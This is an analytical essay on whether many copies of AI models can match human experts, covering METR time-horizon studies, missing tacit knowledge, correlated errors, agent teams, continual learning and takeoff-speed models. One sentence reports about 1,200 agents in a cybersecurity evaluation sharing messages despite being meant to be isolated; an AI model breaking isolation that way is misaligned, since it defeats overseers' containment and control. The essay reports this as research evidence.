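In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

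METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers had much less context than professionals have in their own jobs. METR got a rough idea of how much context matters in 2025, when it asked contractors to fix a handful of problems in its own code. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The contractors could program well, so most of the difference presumably came from not knowing the system.

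If an insider is ten times as fast as an outsider, a 27-hour task for METR's testers would take her less than three hours. A bank that wanted to replace its payment engineer would care about the second number. At METR's rate of doubling, models would cover a tenfold gap in about a year:

log₂(10) × 3.6 months ≈ 12 months

This assumes horizons on insiders' tasks grow just as fast, which is doubtful if progress depends on facts nobody has given the model.

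The human times are uncertain in other ways too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the testers. An error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case, but it could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better testers.

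AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work, which is done by insiders. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's longest. The comparison is loose because some of the models differed, but the insiders' familiarity with the work could plausibly explain a gap of that size on its own.

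It probably can't account for the gap at higher reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam thinks real work is much messier than a benchmark. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to fix "the problem from yesterday", and a colleague would know what she meant. OpenAI's figure was still very low after Naam adjusted it to allow for unclear or impossible requests.

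Agents' success at OpenAI also varies a lot with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Like the bank's payment system, that code probably has a lot of history that nobody wrote down, but it may also just be harder to write.

METR once compared AI models with people who knew a problem extremely well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and over two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated, partly from interviews with two of the most active contributors, that each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5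 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

The speedrun's code and records are public, so the models didn't lack documents. But the contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. They know which ideas failed, while a model that reads only the successful entries may have to rediscover those failures by trying the ideas itself.

### Developers working in their own code

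Unwritten knowledge of a codebase also mattered in METR's best-known experiment on people, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

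The participants took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Several developers complained that the models lacked knowledge that everyone on the project had. One said a model couldn't tell that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. This is nearly the same as the case of the bank engineer's redundant check. AI also slowed developers down more on work they knew well, where they had the most knowledge that the model lacked.

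But missing context was one of several likely causes. The models of the time often wrote poor code, and developers spent a lot of time reviewing suggestions they then rejected. The developers were also too optimistic about when AI would help. The trial wasn't designed to measure these causes separately, so it doesn't show how much of the 19% came from the models' lack of unwritten knowledge.

That result is now out of date. METR ran a second trial from August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial were taking about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. Many developers had held back work they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. The developers were still working mostly on their own projects, so better models had apparently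 overcome part of the earlier disadvantage without anyone writing down everything the developers knew.

It has become hard to find people willing to work without AI, so a newer study design compares people using different AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. But everyone worked on the same assigned script, so the pilot can't show whether newer models also cope better with a project's unwritten history.

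### Why checkable tasks are easier

Models do best where a computer can check the answer, partly because developers can train them on thousands of checked attempts, as they did with AlphaProof. Developers can't train them this way to choose a research direction, because the result may take months to arrive and people may disagree about whether it was any good.

A checkable task is also easier to do. A model that can run the tests can detect that its program has failed and try again, as the agents in TasteVal could when they had their scores. An automatic checker may also pass work that a person wouldn't accept. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In one such study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the tests for 38% of a small set of tasks from open-source projects, but none of it was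 ready to use because it lacked things such as documentation and proper tests of its own.

METR's latest tests include two kinds of work that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new ways of evaluating AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs may have failed partly because the models didn't know which evaluations METR already had and which it still needed, which its staff could tell them. The skill of judging philosophical arguments seems harder to pass on in writing.

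However, experts' own standards can be unreliable. To test models' taste, Anthropic built TASTE, in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Anthropic then had the researchers discuss their scores and kept the judgements they were most confident about. It estimates that people agree with the finished test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

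The gap between 60% and 77% is evidence that the model lacks something the researchers share. But the 53% figure suggests that much of what an individual researcher calls taste is personal opinion or noise, and a model would be no worse without that part.

### Finding out what a failed copy lacked

None of these studies tested the same model on the same job with and without an insider's knowledge, so explanations of why the models failed are still partly guesswork. The bank could run such a test fairly cheaply. It could give a model only the code and ask it to review fifty old proposals for changing the payment system whose results the bank already knows. It could then repeat the test with the engineer's incident notes, and again with a set of her past decisions and their results.

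If the notes close most of the gap, the model had the skill but lacked context, so the bank needs to give the notes to every copy it runs. If the past decisions help, the bank can teach the engineer's standards by example. If the model still approves the proposals that went wrong, it probably lacks the skill, so the bank needs a better model.

The evidence so far suggests that the acquisition objection is failing for well-defined work, including some work that requires judgement. It is still strong for invention and for recognising when a whole project has gone wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the question and the resources, and more background documents would probably not have fixed their papers. The agents' failures may be temporary, since developers could train a model on good and bad research decisions if they find a reliable way to score them.

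The location objection explains why a model can match METR's testers on a day's work and still struggle with a few hours' work inside OpenAI. This is less of an obstacle in jobs where employers already use outsiders. Firms pay well for contractors who arrive knowing nothing about the workplace, so a model that reaches a contractor's level is worth copying for every job that a firm would have given to a contractor.

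## Studies of many copies working and learning together

A firm that would have hired one contractor needs only one copy of a model. The bigger claims for copying, such as Amodei's "country of geniuses", involve thousands of copies at once. A thousand copies could be worth far less than a thousand experts if they all make the same mistakes, interfere with each other's work or fail to retain what they learned the day before.

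### Why identical weights give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. The model reads each chosen token before the next is picked, so a single early difference can lead two copies to different plans.

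Context has a similar effect. A copy that has read the bank's incident notes will calculate different scores from one that hasn't.

Copies can differ even when the software always picks the top-scoring token. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. A server handles many users' requests together, and how many it handles at once can change the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this may change which one the software picks.

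Only context gives a copy information that the others lack. Random sampling and rounding only change which of the model's possible answers a copy gives.

### How often copies make the same mistakes

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much this variation helps. They gave the same questions to up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open models. On school maths problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of the 30 copies was right 54% of the time. But when they chose the most common answer, accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points between 2 copies and 30. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, asking more copies makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

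Raising the temperature didn't solve this. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried it with one model, the right answer appeared more often among the copies' answers, but the other new answers were spread across different wrong ones, so voting was no more accurate than before.

Most of these models had to answer before they explained their reasoning, which is not how people use current models. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies, which suggests that voting helps modern models more. However, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 paper on models that grade answers, estimates that ten repeated ratings by one model are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Models that reasoned by default showed no clear advantage in that study.

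Copies also give similar responses when there is no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

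In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the responses. But they object to how Jiang and colleagues interpreted the similarity scores in the original study. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither group gave the requests to people, who might also often write about rivers.

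Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. This helps an owner who wants a thousand copies to work on one unsolved problem, because telling each copy to start from a different idea takes almost no effort.

Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

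*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Mixing models can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges for labelling products in online shops. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The panel outperformed each of its members.

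### What a thousand opinions are worth

Suppose that n copies estimate the same quantity, such as how long a project will take. Their estimates are equally reliable, with errors of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of:

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second factor is there because each copy's error tends to go in the same direction as the other n − 1 errors. The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the copies are worth:

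m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.3, that is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. A million copies would be hardly any better, because m cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes.

| Copies | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

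The last column uses the average correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between copies of one model. They also asked models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Error shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the total squared error, so averaging even infinitely many copies could have removed only about 13%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) checked the formula on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about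 94% of the time.

Human experts also share errors, especially if they trained in the same place, so a thousand economists provide fewer than a thousand independent opinions. The copies' disadvantage depends on how much more correlated their errors are than those of the people they would replace.

The formula applies to copies that all judge the same thing. If the bank asks a thousand copies whether it can safely remove the two-hour delay, it may get the equivalent of three opinions. If it gives them a thousand separate repairs, and each copy has a 90% chance of success, it can expect 900 successful repairs however correlated the copies are. Correlation does make the total less predictable. Its standard deviation is:

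√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each of a thousand repairs has a 0.9 chance of success, the standard deviation of the number that succeed is about 9 if failures are independent and about 165 if their correlation is 0.3. A bank that relies on one model could therefore have a month in which hundreds of repairs fail for the same reason, which would be very unlikely with a thousand unrelated contractors.

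When a computer can check the answer, only one copy has to succeed. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of working, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a correct proof. But if the model never produces the idea needed for the proof, every attempt will fail.

### When a team does better than one agent

Few large jobs come divided into a thousand separate repairs. Someone has to split up the work and fit the results together, and this can take more effort than the extra workers contribute.

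*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. Teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the results varied widely with the task.

Teams did best at financial analysis, where those with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. Teams did worst at planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where they scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object in three steps. The teams split these steps among agents and used much of their budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks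 that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time.

The models in that study date from 2025, and some of the results come from only 20 tasks. The fixed budget also makes the test strict, since an owner with spare chips may not mind using more computation to get a better result.

Newer studies let teams spend more. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs, alone or with the option to delegate parts to other agents. On randomly chosen tasks, teams passed only 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than single agents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

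Teams had a larger advantage on hard tasks, but much of that advantage seems to have come from checking the work more thoroughly. In one task, the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. With helpers, it reached 77%. But when Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to the single agent's prompt, telling it to explore the original first and check its program against it, it reached 75% alone. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 points.

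*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) used some of the same tasks and found a larger benefit from teams, at three to seven times the cost. Most of the teams also took longer than a single agent. When the lead agent waited for its workers to report back, a team typically took more than three times as long.

The most efficient teams used their workers only for planning. The workers explored what the original program did, and the lead then wrote and checked the code itself. These teams did as well as teams that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the results, but using more than four workers to write code added little, because they split the program into more pieces for the lead to fit together. Using more than four checkers also added little, because they found few new facts about the program.

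A strong lead with weaker, cheaper planners got almost half the benefit of an all-strong team for about 14% of the extra cost. An owner with one expert model may therefore do better to run a few copies with many cheaper assistants than to use the expert in every position.

Samway and colleagues found the largest gains from teams on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. The two groups used different agent software and gave the lead agents different instructions, which may explain the different results.

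Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because they have to coordinate. A team of n workers has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for 8 workers and 499,500 for 1,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents building applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and used more in larger teams.

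Patel expects AI firms to avoid most of this overhead, because their copies would exchange internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words. The coding teams in these studies still communicated through written messages and shared files.

### Large projects built by teams of agents

Some much larger teams have succeeded. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The copies had no manager. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, and chose a different task if another copy had already claimed that one.

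This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each copy could fix a different one. Then the team tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was effectively one giant test. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the files in each trial and the new compiler to compile the rest. Different copies could then find bugs in different files.

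The compiler could eventually build a working version of Linux, but it was far from expert work. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations turned off, and adding new features to the compiler often broke old ones.

Another project shows what can happen when copies check each other's work without an objective test. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes how the programmer Maurice Heumann used Claude and OpenAI models to reconstruct the code of a 2009 video game. In the first month, the agents wrote readable code that behaved wrongly. A reviewing agent approved it, partly because the other agents had left comments justifying their changes. Heumann then had a program compare every reconstructed function with the original game, byte by byte. Trying to fix the first month's code took longer than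 starting again would have. He eventually had as many as 17 agents working at once, and 83% of the functions now match exactly.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check them. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the result using general tools and a shared database. A proof this long consists of many smaller results, so different agents can prove different parts and rely on the checker to catch mistakes.

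Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* mentions an even larger team of 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved a famous maths problem in a few days. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had shared messages even though they were supposed to be isolated. Experiments on models that were not trained alongside other agents may therefore underestimate how well newer copies can work together.

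Better organisation also helps. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared an older and a newer system for coordinating agents at Cursor, which makes programming software. Both systems built the database program SQLite from scratch, and the newer one produced work of similar quality at much lower cost.

### Learning on the job

Copies of a model can divide up a project as a team and still start the next day without what they learned from it. In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that this is the main reason companies get less use out of AI models than the models' abilities would suggest. He compared the problem to learning the saxophone, which a child does by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. He imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who then tries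 to play from the instructions. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

The comparison is a little unfair to models, because a new copy starts with every skill in its weights. It is more like a trained musician reading another musician's notes on an unfamiliar piece than like a beginner. But Patel is right that some of what people learn from practice never gets into notes.

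Developers have several ways to carry lessons from one session to the next, and each of them loses something.

**Written notes** are the simplest way for copies to share what they learn. Carlini told his copies to keep a record of the project's progress for later sessions. A stuck copy often listed the approaches that had failed, which saved the next copy from repeating them. But notes contain only what a copy noticed and could put into words. Patel suggests that this limit could help, since putting a lesson into words forces the writer to work out what matters.

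**Long context** lets the copy keep the whole record of its work instead of a summary, including details that didn't seem important at the time. But it costs more to run, and the copy may use the record badly. Heumann's agents tended to drift from their instructions, so he had them reread the instructions every hour. He also had the software condense their records when the context was 42% full, instead of waiting until 90%.

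Lyu and colleagues tested whether a long memory helped. They let some agents continue the same conversation for many hours, and regularly replaced others with fresh copies that had no memory of the earlier work but inherited the code. The fresh copies made faster early progress in every comparison. The agents with long conversations tended to make small changes to the same code with little improvement.

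So changing students after every mistake can work, as long as each one leaves something the next can use. An unfinished program preserves many of its author's decisions, even if no one wrote down the reasons. A saxophone student leaves nothing comparable, and the bank's engineer may not either when she decides not to make a dangerous change.

**Retrieval** keeps the record outside the model's context and searches it for relevant parts. The record can then hold decades of documents, but the search can miss something important. A copy asked to make the payment system faster will find the reason for the two-hour delay only if the search connects the request with an old note about a partner bank's late files.

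Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a system that stores an expert's corrections and retrieves them when similar work comes up. In a small pilot, answers based on simple searches of a professional's documents scored 0.717 out of 1, and adding a structured account of the professional's methods and style raised the score to 0.957. This suggests that documents alone are a poor substitute for an explanation of how someone works, but the evidence is weak because their company makes the system and another AI model gave the scores. They also acknowledge that many methods could explain any limited set of an expert's decisions, so a system that observes the expert may infer the wrong one.

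**Further training** changes the model's weights, so it can store habits that nobody has put into words. This comes closest to the child adjusting her breath. In Weber and Taneja's design, the expert's corrections become training data once there are enough of them, and the system rejects any update that lowers the quality of its answers.

Training usually needs many examples to change a model's behaviour reliably, which is a serious limitation because a person can learn a lasting lesson from one bad failure. Too much training on a narrow set of examples can also damage the model's other skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Removing one mistaken lesson from the weights is much harder than deleting a mistaken note. The bank would also have to test every new version before trusting it with payments.

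In late 2026, continual learning in practice still consists mostly of stored text, as Pathways AI reported. The large projects in this section also relied on files and databases. Developers release new model versions every few months, and these can include lessons from customers who allow training on their records. For the bank, a new version is more like a new engineer with a better education than the same engineer with more experience.

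### Combining what the copies learn

If copies could learn on the job, they could pool what they learned in a way that no group of people can. Patel compares a future AI firm with Tesla, whose self-driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. In that firm, a central model would learn from every copy's experience and then send out new copies with all of that knowledge. In the June 2025 essay, he argued that a model able to do this might soon become superintelligent even if its underlying methods never improved again, because it would be learning every job in the economy at once.

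A thousand copies that each work for a month have 83 years of experience between them. If they all work at one bank, much of that experience is the same, and adding copies does not make serious failures more frequent. The advantage is greater when the copies are spread across many workplaces. Suppose each bank has one serious payment failure every four years. An engineer at one bank would see about five in a twenty-year career, but copies at 500 banks would see about 125 in a year.

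That could give a model the data it needs to learn her judgement about dangerous changes. But the banks would have to agree to share records of their worst mistakes, which they have good reasons to keep private. Each bank could instead train its own version and share only the changes to the weights, although those changes can also reveal something about the records.

Combining the versions is harder than copying them. Suppose that two banks start with the same weights W, and training changes them by A at one bank and B at the other. The average of the two versions is:

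W + (A + B) ÷ 2

Averaging the two banks' versions applies only half of each change, so a lesson that only one version learned may become too weak to affect the combined model's behaviour. Adding both changes in full, to give W + A + B, can preserve the lessons if they involve different parts of the model's behaviour. If the lessons conflict, the combined model may do worse than either bank's version. Training a single model on both banks' records avoids the problem but requires the banks to hand over those records.

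Copies can also pass on their mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read each other's answers and revise their own, which nearly doubled their accuracy on the school maths problems. But reading one other copy's answer helped as much as reading 29. Much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think, since most of the models had given their first answers before reasoning. Accuracy was about one point lower in groups of 30 than in groups of five, perhaps because copies adopted a wrong step that several others had made.

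A shared set of notes creates the same risk over a longer period. If one copy wrongly records that the two-hour delay serves no purpose, every copy that reads the note may believe it. Even accurate notes make the copies' judgements more alike, which makes a second opinion less valuable. The bank could keep a few copies away from the notes and have them review the others' plans, but those reviewers would not know why the delay was there.

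## Estimates of how far copies would speed AI progress

An AI company can use copies of an expert model to build its next model, and if that model is better, its copies will build the one after it faster. Takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, depends largely on how much progress the extra copies add.

### From copies to speed

Takeoff models usually contain an equation for research, much as economists describe a factory's output in terms of its workers and machines. A simple version is:

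rate of progress = A × L^λ × C^β

L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and A covers everything else, such as how hard the remaining problems are. The exponents λ and β set how much each input matters. If λ were 1, doubling the labour would double the rate of progress. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. This shortfall is called the parallel penalty. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast.

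A forecaster finds L by multiplying the number of copies by their speed and by how much of an expert's work each one can do. Missing tacit knowledge lowers the last factor. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, allow that the first AIs able to do all of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. They expect this handicap to shrink quickly, because developers have been halving the computing power a model needs for a given task about every six months.

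Multiplying the number of copies by their speed is a simplification, because making a copy think 30 times faster adds no colleagues to coordinate with. If λ is 0.5 and computing power is no obstacle, replacing each researcher with 30 copies makes progress about 5.5 times as fast. Making all the copies 30 times faster as well would raise that to about 164 times as fast. But an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week, however fast the researcher thinks.

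### Five researchers' guesses

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies had replaced each person at their company, each with that person's skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much labour. The copies had their own chips to run on, and computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how long the company would need for progress that would normally take years.

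Forethought summarises their answers as progress 2 to 20 times faster. If 900-fold labour acts as a simple power, the implied exponents are:

ln 2 ÷ ln 900 ≈ 0.10

ln 20 ÷ ln 900 ≈ 0.44

The individual answers varied even more:

| Researcher | Normal time | Time with copies | Speed-up | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | 0.18 |
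| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 0.16 |

The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 5 expected a larger speed-up over ten years than over three, while researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10-fold to about 3-fold.

These exponents combine the parallel penalty with the shortage of computing power for experiments. Most of the researchers considered that shortage the main limit, and one said their field already had a backlog of experiments. Another worried about the parallel penalty, because copies might be hard to divide among projects and might create work for each other through code review.

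Much of the disagreement was about how much more progress good judgement could get from the available chips. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10-fold to 100-fold, whereas researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered. One interviewee thought competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. The TasteVal results count against that view, because Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best of the recruited experts. But even researchers with good judgement can't always replace a large experiment with a small one, because some techniques work only in large models.

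Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. The interviewees gave their answers in March 2024, when AI agents could do little research. The scenario assumes that each copy has all the skills of the person it replaces, so the guesses apply only if the acquisition objection is wrong.

### Work that copies cannot speed up

Suppose instead that 10% of the time a project takes goes on work that needs local human knowledge, such as asking the one engineer who remembers why an earlier training run failed. If copies do the rest 900 times faster but can't speed up this part, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

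1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 900) ≈ 9.9

Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. Ten times as many copies would raise the speedup only from 9.9 to 9.99, while reducing the human share from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90. Once there are many copies, knowing what they can't do is therefore much more useful than knowing how many there are.

The remaining 10% could also speed up, because people whose work AI has taken over can move to those tasks. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI automates 95% of research tasks, the last 5% would get 20 times as much human effort. In the example above, the last 10% would get ten times as much. If that made it go ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be about 91-fold.

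In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) also allows research spending to move between tasks. In one case, a third of a research budget goes on machines and the rest on people. AI then takes over 90% of the human tasks and becomes infinitely productive at every task that machines do. The remaining human tasks used to take a fifteenth of the budget and, with bottlenecks as strong as Jones assumes, a fifteenth of the time. Having only those tasks left to do makes progress 15 times as fast, and spending the whole budget on them speeds them up another 15-fold, so progress is 15 × 15 = 225 times as fast overall. If AI took over only a quarter of the human tasks, the speed-up would be at most 4-fold.

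The figure of 225 is the upper limit for a company whose machines, including microscopes and other equipment, are infinitely good. Some evidence supports the bottleneck strength Jones chose. He and a co-author estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical estimate was close to the value he uses.

Both calculations assume that extra people can do the remaining work. This is reasonable for interviewing patients or checking reports, but less reasonable for work that depends on what one person knows. For example, ten programmers newly assigned to the bank's payment system wouldn't already know why the two-hour delay is there.

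It is better to get knowledge of that kind into a model. Each piece that one copy learns and passes on reduces the human share for all of them, and if the share falls from 10% to 5%, the ceiling doubles from 10 to 20. AI companies are unusually well placed to do this for their own research because, as Davidson points out in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, they both build the models and produce the records of how people do AI research. The same article reports that Ege Erdil and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expect the need for data from the wider world to slow AI down considerably.

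### Delays that stretch an explosion and delays that stop it

In the estimates so far, copies speed up progress by a fixed amount. But progress could also keep accelerating, because each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better copies. Eth and Davidson call this possibility a software intelligence explosion and illustrate it with a toy model in which AIs make progress by writing papers.

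At the start, the company's chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling needs three papers, because the easiest ideas have gone. Two AIs can write those in 1.5 months. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings get quicker and quicker:

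2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months

The toy model then implies infinite progress within eight months, which in practice means that progress would continue until something outside the model stopped it. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, so growth slows and the explosion ends.

Eth and Davidson sum up the difference in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of:

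2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If r is 3, each one takes 37% less time than the one before. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing.

In September 2026, Davidson considered whether a shortage of data would change this conclusion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes two ways a shortage would slow AI progress.

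Davidson calls one of them the **paradigm tax**. Current models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If AI invents a better design, no such material will exist yet. Models need far more examples than people do, so a few papers written by the AI won't be enough for the next model to learn to use the technique well. An AI that had matched human researchers could therefore fall behind them again after its first big discoveries. To prevent this, the company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, or find a way for models to learn from fewer.

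This is another form of the acquisition objection. The copy that made the discovery may understand it well for the rest of its session, but that understanding isn't in the weights, so other copies would have only the notes it wrote.

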